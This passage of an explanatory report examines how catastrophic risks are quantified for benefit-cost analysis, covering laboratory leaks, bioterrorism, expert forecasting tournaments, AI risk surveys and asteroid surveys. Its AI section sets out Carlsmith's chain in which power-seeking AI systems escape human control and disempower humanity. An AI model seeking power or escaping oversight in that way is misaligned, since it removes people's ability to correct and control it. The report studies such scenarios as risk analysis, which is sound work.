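Some of the spread comes from a difference in units. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories worldwide that, as of 2017, were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread between mammals. Those laboratories would together run a risk of about 0.14% to 1.4% a year at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that a quarter of the relevant research takes place in the United States, so their US range becomes 0.008% to 0.4% worldwide. The two ranges overlap, but their lower ends differ 17-fold.

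Klotz and Sylvester's worst case understates the chance of a pandemic implied by its own inputs. They multiply the 91% chance of at least one escape by the 30% chance that an escape starts a pandemic, which gives 27%. But at a 2.4% chance of escape per laboratory per year, 100 laboratory-years would produce more than two escapes on average, and each could start a pandemic. If the escapes are independent, the chance of at least one pandemic is about 51%.

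The inputs are also weak. With only four recorded infections, the 95% interval for the infection rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.5% per laboratory-year. The count of laboratory-years includes laboratories at containment levels other than the one where the infections occurred, which makes the rate too low. But laboratories that modify flu viruses often take more precautions than average, so the rate may overstate their risk.

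Human error causes the largest disagreement. Ritterson and Casagrande found that it was the dominant source of risk. In their scenarios for an airborne release, a worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail. They found only one source that had measured human error directly in biological laboratories, so they borrowed most of their rates from aerospace and nuclear power. For the planned laboratory in Kansas, the government first estimated about a 70% chance that a release would cause an infection over 50 years, then lowered the estimate to 0.11%. A National Research Council committee criticised the later figure for relying on optimistic and unsupported error rates and for its handling of failures that depend on one another.

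Fouchier's estimate is open to the same criticism. His precautions would have to reduce the risk by a factor of between 3 million and 33 million to bring it from Lipsitch and Inglesby's range down to one pandemic in 33 billion years. That is believable only if no single mistake, such as a worker hiding an exposure, can defeat several of the precautions at once.

### Attackers who choose

Unlike equipment failures in a reactor, terrorist attacks may be aimed at the weakest part of a country's defences. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism with a long event tree. Its analysts treated the attackers' decisions, such as which pathogen to use, as random events with probabilities supplied by experts. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a National Research Council committee objected that an intelligent adversary's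 choices are not random failures, because attackers choose in light of the defences they face and adapt when those defences change. The committee recommended modelling attackers' decisions explicitly and advised against relying on the assessment in its existing form.

The mistake matters most for estimates of risk reduction. Suppose attackers can choose between two pathogens, and an attack succeeds 10% of the time with the first and 8% with the second. Experts think there is an 80% chance that the attackers will choose the first, so the average chance of success is 9.6%. A new vaccine then cuts the first pathogen's success rate to 1%. If the analysis keeps the 80% fixed, the average falls to 2.4%, and the vaccine seems to remove three quarters of the risk. If the attackers switch to the second pathogen, the chance of success is 8%, and the vaccine has removed only a sixth of the risk.

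Gryphon's team calculated that the risk from deliberate infections would match the risk from accidents if someone caused a covert infection once every 50 to 200 years. This let the team avoid estimating the probability of an attack. It is a form of break-even reasoning, which Homeland Security also uses for some of its regulations.

### Chains of argument about AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the same arithmetic to AI systems that escape human control. He divides the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

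| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically become feasible to build | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems with safe goals are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that do very great damage | 65% | 14% |
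| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. His inputs are judgements rather than measured failure rates, and the chain sets them out so that readers can substitute their own. Someone who regards the first two steps as certain, given recent progress in AI, gets 9.9%. The product is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Lowering every step by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, and raising every step by ten points, up to a maximum of 100%, gives 12.7%.

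Critics object that splitting an outcome into many steps biases the product downward. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six hurdles, gave him about an even chance at each and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination. People hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%, and the errors compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If ten steps each have a true probability of 95% and a cautious analyst gives each 80%, the product is 11% instead of 60%. Analysts also tend to forget how much the probabilities of later steps should rise once the earlier ones have happened. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than they seemed at the start. The outcome may also happen without some of the steps.

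The reply is that multiplying the probabilities is valid if each is conditional on the earlier steps, so the remedy is to estimate the steps better. An analyst can assign a step 95% where that is warranted, as Carlsmith does for his last step, and can add the probability of other paths to catastrophe separately. Short chains have their own bias, because a vivid story can seem more likely than its parts allow, so it helps to use both a long chain and a short one. Shulman and Thornley report that Ord used only two steps, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it leads to existential catastrophe, for a total of 10%. That is close to Carlsmith's revised total, although Ord's covers a longer period and more kinds of AI catastrophe. The agreement shows that a six-step chain need not produce a tiny probability, but both estimates still rely on judgement.

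In recent work on AI risk, researchers have tried to base parts of the chain on measurements. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes describing a specific scenario, such as a criminal group using AI in a cyberattack, and breaking it down into quantities such as the number of attackers and their chance of success at each stage. The modeller estimates the risk without AI, then uses test results to judge how much an AI system changes each quantity. If AI raises the chance of success at one stage from 10% to 15% and changes nothing else, the expected damage rises by half. Such models can support claims about relative changes in risk even when the baseline is uncertain.

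Several of these proposals use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that record how the probability of each event depends on others. For example, a network can show that a skilled attacker is more likely to succeed at every stage, so the stages are not independent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how modellers can start from an expert's estimate and update it as they test new systems. Experts still have to judge how a test score translates into success in the real world. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) says the field still needs large worked case studies. A more basic difficulty, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), is that the classical method assumes analysts can specify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. Rasmussen's team missed important failures in machines whose designs it could inspect,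 and AI developers understand much less about how their systems work internally.

### When the argument may be wrong

A missing branch is one of many ways in which a calculation can fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

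P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is just under one in a billion. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total risk is therefore about 1,000 times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

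A 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals, though many were only rounding or copying mistakes. The other input, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, has much less support. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be just as unlikely if the argument were flawed can keep the original estimate of one in a billion.

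Ord and colleagues argue that when a report's calculated risk is close to zero, a flaw is more likely to mean that the report understates the risk than overstates it, because almost any alternative is higher. For moderate risks, the correction is small and can go either way. If the argument behind a 2% pandemic risk has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it were, the total is 2.3%.

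Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that Fouchier's argument is flawed, and that if it is, the risk is 0.01% a year, the lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The correction then raises the total risk to about one in a million a year, some 33,000 times his estimate. The same correction applies to physics experiments. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40) that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a total risk that low, although the physics may still give good reason to think the collider is safe.

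A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both will be flawed one time in a million. In the example, the total risk would fall from about one in a million to about two in a billion. Without the second argument, adding safeguards of the kind the report already models would help far less. Cutting the calculated risk from one in a billion to one in 10 billion would lower the total by less than 0.1%, because the first argument would be just as likely to be flawed.

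## Probabilities from experts and forecasters

When records are missing and nobody has measured the links in a chain of events, somebody has to judge the probabilities. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting these judgements from experts and combining them. It can prevent some errors, such as experts answering different questions without realising it, but it cannot supply evidence that the experts lack.

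### How elicitation works

The organisers define the event precisely enough that everyone would later agree whether it had happened. They then choose the experts, and this choice can largely determine the result. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on nearly the same question among people attending a public event at Harvard. People who worry about a danger are more likely to attend an event about it. Similarly, specialists may differ from the public because some of them chose their field thinking the danger was serious.

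Organisers can judge how far to trust each expert by adding calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know but the experts do not. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to turn the results into weights. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below their lowest value, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above their highest value. Cooke's calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least as far from this pattern as the expert did. He multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to experts with very poor calibration.

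This method penalises overconfidence heavily. If the true answers to 20 questions split 2, 8, 8 and 2 across an expert's four intervals, the expert gets a calibration score of about 0.62. If they split 5, 5, 5 and 5, ten fall outside the expert's ranges instead of the expected two, and the score is about 0.00014. The first expert would get nearly all the weight, even if the second gave much narrower ranges. The method works best when the calibration questions closely resemble the real one. For an unprecedented catastrophe, the organisers have to assume that experts who are accurate on ordinary questions will also be accurate on the catastrophe.

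In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the exchange of reasons can expose misunderstandings. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three such rounds with 272 AI experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Answers may converge because the experts learned from each other, or just because they moved towards the majority.

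### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts in the invented country estimate the ten-year probability of the pandemic its government fears at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 1% and 8.7%. The analyst can combine these estimates by taking the mean, the median or the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate the geometric mean of the odds, the analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability.

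| Rule | Combined probability | Benefit of a 5% relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0% | $8.9 billion |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.29% | $1.3 billion |
| Median | 0.2% | $0.9 billion |

The $5 billion programme passes only if the analyst uses the mean, although the experts' answers are the same in every row.

Each rule has a weakness. The highest answer, 8.7%, makes up 87% of the mean, which falls to 0.33% without that expert. The median would be the same if the highest answer were 80%. The geometric mean of odds has the advantage of doubling when every expert learns something that doubles their odds, but it is very sensitive to tiny answers. If the lowest expert said 0.000001% instead of 0.01%, the combined probability would fall to about 0.05%, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of a 2022 forecasting tournament,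 excludes answers of exactly zero on the grounds that nobody can be infinitely confident that humans will not go extinct.

For benefit-cost analysis, the simple mean has the best justification if each expert is equally likely to have the right probability, because the expected benefit then depends only on the average, as it does with an uncertain risk reduction. An analyst who instead regards the answers as noisy readings of the same evidence has a case for the geometric mean. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on uncertainty in AI forecasts, treats the geometric mean of odds as the default but accepts that there is a reasonable argument for the simple mean. Because there is so little agreement about which rule to use, an analyst should report the individual answers and check whether the choice of rule changes the conclusion.

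### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, research on superforecasters grew out of four geopolitical tournaments that a US intelligence research agency funded between 2011 and 2015 to find better ways of eliciting and combining forecasts.

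The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, and then revised them. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations. They could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for the long-run questions they rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

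The table gives median forecasts for 2100. Hadshar reports the AI forecasts, Williams reports the biorisk forecasts in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports the nuclear forecasts. "Experts" are specialists in the risk being forecast. The last column gives Toby Ord's estimates from *The Precipice* (2020).

| Danger | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord |
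|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% | 17% |

The two groups differ twofold on nuclear catastrophe but a hundredfold on extinction from an engineered pathogen. Ord's figures are one person's judgements, cover 20 more years, and include permanent disasters that leave survivors. Those differences alone are unlikely to explain why his estimate for engineered pathogens is 330 times the superforecasters' while his nuclear estimate is about the same as theirs. Ord considers engineered pathogens 33 times as dangerous as nuclear weapons, whereas the superforecasters think nuclear weapons are about seven times as likely to cause extinction. A government using these estimates to divide money between the two dangers would therefore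 have opposite priorities depending on whose estimates it used.

The row for engineered pathogens also has the weakest support. The organisers feared that written arguments could help an attacker, so they asked about this risk only in separate surveys before and after the tournament. Fourteen biological risk experts, eight of them graduate students, completed the first survey, but only seven completed the second. The organisers had recruited partly among people who study existential risk.

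Discussion hardly narrowed the gaps between the experts and the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views, despite rewards for good arguments. On extinction from engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' median fell about tenfold between the two surveys, while the experts' median rose slightly. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, some participants blamed the format, which they described as slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

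The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to look for questions that could settle the dispute by 2030. According to its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

Some of the tournament forecasts are hard to reconcile. Williams reports that the biological risk experts gave a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, while the superforecasters gave 4%. Yet when asked how many bioweapon attacks would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, the median expert answered zero, and the superforecasters expected about 0.2. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with the paths to disaster, or that the experts had other paths in mind.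 The experts may also have expected most of the danger after 2050.

Participants forecast a lower risk of natural pandemics than the historical record implies. Teams most often put the historical rate of natural pandemics that killed more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20–24% chance of one by 2100. Superforecasters gave a median of 3.6% and experts 8.1%, because they expected better medicine to reduce the danger. Madhav and colleagues' simulations also include vaccines but produce a much higher probability. They give a 0.8% yearly chance of more than 80 million deaths, or about 1% of humanity. At a constant rate, that comes to 47% by 2100, 13 times the superforecasters' figure.

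Both groups expected most of the AI risk to come well after 2030. If the superforecasters' 2.13% risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were spread evenly over the years, about 0.2 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. They forecast a 0.01% risk by then, roughly a twentieth of that. The experts forecast 0.35%, about a quarter of what an even spread of their 12% would imply.

### How the forecasts have scored

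By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
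| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of the four outcomes favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by between 2 and 4 to 1. Together they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they are far from independent because faster general progress in AI could have produced all of them. The combined evidence is therefore closer in strength to that from a single outcome.

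The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. Here, as with AI, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, but with AI this made their forecasts more accurate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

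Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation.

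Underestimating AI progress only partly explains superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to substitute fully for human labour, or something equally transformative, would arrive by 2070. Hadshar reports that, among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Most of the remaining sixfold gap must come from disagreement about what such AI would do and whether people could control it, which the resolved questions did not test.

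### Surveys and panels on AI

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), each respondent who got an extinction question saw one of three versions. All three were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
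| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last version describes only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more probable than the first. But its median is twice as high, and the 2022 survey had the same result. Mentioning a particular cause seems to make the disaster easier to imagine. The gap between the median and the mean within each version matters even more for benefit-cost analysis, because the choice between them changes the baseline about threefold in the first version.

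Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, which is normal for a survey this large but could bias the results. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. They may be unaware of important arguments, or researchers who were already worried may have been more likely to read safety research.

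The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and has run a separate study of AI-enabled biological risk. In May and June 2026, it asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probabilities for two scenarios. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the medians are 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, they are 1% and 10%.

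An analyst who needs a single baseline also has to know how likely each scenario is. An earlier round of the survey asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best description of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios, then revised its report after readers objected, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. A scenario's expected share of the panel can differ from its probability. For example, someone who is certain that 2030 will be a borderline case may expect the panel to split 60 to 40 without giving the more popular scenario a 60% chance.

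Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study produced much higher estimates, partly because its threshold was much lower. Its experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 without new measures. The study counted harm as catastrophic if it involved more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. At $14 million per statistical life, 1 million deaths amount to a loss of $14 trillion, which is 140 times the financial threshold. An analyst therefore cannot multiply these probabilities by a single damage figure.

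Unusually, the researchers also asked how much prevention would help. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the experts' mean probability of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to about 12% if companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", a relative reduction of over 40%. This estimate can't yet be converted into a risk reduction per dollar, because the researchers deliberately did not specify the measures or their cost. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

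### Rare events and tiny probabilities

Superforecasters have shown their skill mainly on questions that resolve within about two years, which give them plenty of feedback. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because catastrophe questions provide almost no feedback.

Testing forecasts of rare events also requires many questions. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many unlikely events a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.01% chance. If none of the events happens, each question favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.01, so it would take about 300 independent questions to favour it by 20 to 1. A forecaster with an excellent record on everyday politics can therefore overstate small risks a hundredfold with little effect on their scores.

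The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk. This is a direct but limited test of whether short-run accuracy can settle the dispute. An analyst cannot use these results to justify giving more weight to either the superforecasters' low estimates or the experts' high ones.

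Reciprocal scores seem to support the low estimates. Hadshar reports that the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. For AI experts, the figures were 0.24% and 3%, but the top fifth was only five people. Both groups predicted the experts equally well, but superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The scores may therefore partly reflect how well superforecasters know each other's views.

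Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a public survey of college graduates that accompanied the tournament, the median respondent put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5%, and of extinction caused by AI at 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers gave respondents examples of unlikely events and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". The estimates of AI risk were nearly a million times lower. People who answer in percentages may treat 1% as the smallest sensible answer, while examples with very long odds may pull answers towards those odds. The follow-up changed the format and introduced the examples at the same time, so it does not show which had the larger effect.

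A member of the institute's staff, commenting on the tournament announcement, expected the effect to be smaller for the participants, because most experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but if the format changed experts' answers by a factor of 1,000 instead of a million, the effect would still far exceed every other disagreement in this section. Organisers can test for it by randomly assigning experts to answer in percentages or odds, with and without examples. They can also check whether the answers are coherent, for instance by asking about both an event and one of its causes.

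### The objection to using these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count how often similar events have happened, but no past events are similar enough to an AI catastrophe. The second is to calculate the probability from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for how AI will develop and how society will respond. The third is personal judgement, but nobody can check whether a forecaster judges rare events well. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a democratic government needs reasons its citizens can examine before it restricts their freedom, and that an expert's unexplained number is not such a reason.

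Much of the evidence from the tournament and the surveys supports them. titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny extinction risk. That estimate would describe current systems, but the worry is about future ones.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus replies that probabilities make people accountable, because others can later check who forecast AI progress well. She sees probabilities as a complement to scenario planning and other qualitative methods. Accountability is a good reason to record forecasts of AI progress, but a weaker reason to record forecasts of extinction, because forecasters cannot build a track record of predicting it.

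Another reply is that if nobody can show that the risk is high, nobody can show that it is negligible either. A government that spends nothing on prevention is acting as if the risk were too low to justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor would partly agree, since they favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. Their disagreement with the forecasters is then about which policies require a probability estimate.

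Some spending decisions can be the same despite a large disagreement about the risk. Suppose the US government had considered a programme in 2022 that would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by 5% in relative terms. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of Americans, or 34 million people, the loss would be about $480 trillion at $14 million per death. The programme's benefit before discounting would be about $2.4 billion on the superforecasters' 0.01% baseline and about $83 billion on the experts' 0.35%. The benefit would exceed the cost of a $1 billion programme on either estimate, but that of a $50 billion programme only on the experts'. However, the risk could be lower than the superforecasters' median, and the assumed 5% reduction is as hard to check as the baseline.

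### AI forecasters

AI systems have recently caught up with skilled human forecasters on short-run questions. They roughly matched professional forecasters in Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate benchmark.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) objects that part of that benchmark gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. A forecaster can do well on those questions by copying the price. After correcting for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus found none that beat the price. A catastrophe that has never happened has no market price based on long experience.

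In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the extinction question that AI researchers had been asked. The models' median answer was 10%, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied more, with 90% falling between 0% and 70%. Kauk warns that the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys. The models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations.

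The models' agreement therefore adds little evidence. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have correlation r, averaging their forecasts is only as accurate as averaging those of n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of 241 models is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. The same formula applies to human experts who have read the same books, and adding more of them to a panel cannot remove an error they share.

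AI forecasters may be more useful for testing questions. They can cheaply answer thousands of versions of a question, which would help researchers find wordings that produce incoherent answers before asking a human panel. They can also forecast many short-run events that affect the risk of a catastrophe, such as whether a laboratory will adopt a safety measure, and analysts can score those forecasts within months.

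## Programmes whose effect on risk can be calculated

For a few programmes, analysts can calculate most of the risk reduction from physical measurements and production data instead of relying on expert judgement. The clearest case is the search for asteroids that could hit Earth.

### Counting asteroids

*Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* (Stokes, Barbee and colleagues, 2017), a study for NASA, estimates how often asteroids hit the Earth by multiplying the number of near-Earth asteroids by the average rate at which each one hits. Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have missed from how often their telescopes detect ones already in the catalogue. If nearly every large asteroid a telescope detects is already known, few large ones remain to be found. In simulations of 100,000 orbits, an average near-Earth asteroid hit the Earth about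 once in 600 million years.

| Diameter | Estimated number | Average time between impacts | Share found by about 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 m | 493,000 | 1,200 years | 2% |
| Over 140 m | 25,000 | 24,000 years | 25% |
| Over 1 km | 934 | 645,000 years | 94% |

The same method predicts that an object at least 3 metres wide hits the atmosphere about once a year, which is close to the observed rate of large fireballs. Forecasts of unprecedented catastrophes can rarely be checked this way.

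The researchers estimated the damage by simulating impacts with varying locations, speeds and densities, and calculating the resulting blasts, heat and tsunamis. For the largest impacts, which could disrupt the climate worldwide, they drew the share of humanity affected from ranges in an earlier study. Casualties averaged about 2,500 a year, although almost every year has none. Impacts with global effects accounted for 98% of the average.

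### What a catalogue changes

Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit, they can usually rule out an impact for the next century. If they find that it will hit, governments may have time to deflect it. An asteroid survey therefore lowers the probability of an impact without warning, but the overall probability of an impact falls only if somebody deflects the asteroid.

Stokes and colleagues expected existing telescopes to have found 43% of asteroids over 140 metres by 2023. The other 57%, about 14,000 asteroids, would pose a 0.24% chance per century of an impact without warning. Finding 90% of the total would lower that chance to 0.04%. The researchers identified several systems that could do this within 9 to 25 years, for $750 million to $2 billion. The chance of an unwarned impact per century would fall by 0.2 percentage points, or by 0.1 to 0.26 points per billion dollars.

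Most of these impacts would devastate a region rather than the whole world. For asteroids over 1 kilometre across, earlier searches had cut the chance per century of an impact without warning from about 1 in 6,400 to about 1 in 108,000.

### The two NASA studies

NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) made the same kind of comparison 14 years earlier. The table compares the two studies. Each starts from the risk left after the searches already under way at the time.

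| | 2003 study | 2017 study |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties a year without a new survey | 300, from 2008 | 180, from 2023 |
| Casualties a year after a 90% survey | Under 30 | Under 80 |
| Share of starting risk from global effects | 30% | 95% |
| Share from tsunamis | 53% | About 1% |
| Share from regional damage on land | 17% | 5% |
| Cost of the survey | $236–397 million | $750 million–$2 billion |

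The 2003 study valued a statistical life at $1.6 million worldwide, so 270 fewer casualties a year would be worth about $430 million a year, although its tsunami "casualties" were partly a stand-in for property damage. The 2017 study used $2.08 million, added injuries and property damage, and valued the whole remaining risk at $757 million a year. On that basis, reducing casualties from 180 to 80 a year would save about $420 million a year. On either study's figures, a survey that reached its goal would recover its cost within about five years.

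The estimated number of asteroids over 1 kilometre changed little between the studies, from 1,100 to 934, but expected tsunami casualties fell from about 160 a year to about 2, largely because the researchers had better models of how impacts make waves. Even in this case, estimates of how often impacts occur are much more reliable than estimates of their consequences.

### Choosing a telescope

Stokes and colleagues also compared individual search systems. The ground telescope's cost in the table is calculated from its published benefit-cost ratio. The last column includes risk that earlier searches had already removed.

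| System | Cost | Benefit in first five years | Benefit per dollar | Regional risk removed after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing telescopes only | – | $0.33 billion | – | 61% |
| New 2 m telescope on the ground | $0.08 billion | $1.46 billion | 17.7 | 64% |
| 0.5 m infrared telescope in space | $0.77 billion | $2.52 billion | 3.3 | 87% |
| 1 m infrared telescope in space | $1.23 billion | $2.53 billion | 2.1 | 90% |

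The ground telescope has by far the best benefit-cost ratio, but no ground system in the study would find 90% of the asteroids over 140 metres within 25 years. The smaller space telescope costs about $680 million more than the ground telescope and provides about $1.07 billion more in benefits over five years, so it is worth the extra money. Doubling the width of its mirror costs another $460 million and adds almost no benefit in that time.

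These benefits depend on what governments do with a warning, which the study did not examine. The existing telescopes would have produced $0.33 billion of benefits anyway, so the smaller space telescope adds about $2.2 billion over five years. It breaks even within those five years if governments would prevent at least 35% of the harm from the impacts it predicts. Even a $10 billion deflection mission would add only about $20 million to the expected cost, because the chance of needing one is about 0.2% a century.

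In 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft changed the orbit of an asteroid about 150 metres wide by crashing into it. Nobody has tried this with an asteroid a kilometre wide, and asteroids of roughly that size and above account for most of the telescope's benefit. If the telescope helped only against regional impacts, its benefits would be $578 million after ten years, which is less than its cost, and $1.4 billion after twenty.

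The timing of the benefits is also doubtful. The researchers credit a telescope with benefits from its first year, but an asteroid found only a year before impact could not be deflected in time. Evacuation could still save people from a regional impact. On the other hand, the catalogue stays useful for decades after the telescope stops working.

These figures cover people worldwide. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so a US-only analysis would include about 4 of the 100 casualties avoided each year. At the US transport department's $14.2 million per statistical life, avoiding those 4 is worth about $60 million a year. The smaller space telescope would then take about 13 years to recover its cost, ignoring discounting and property damage.

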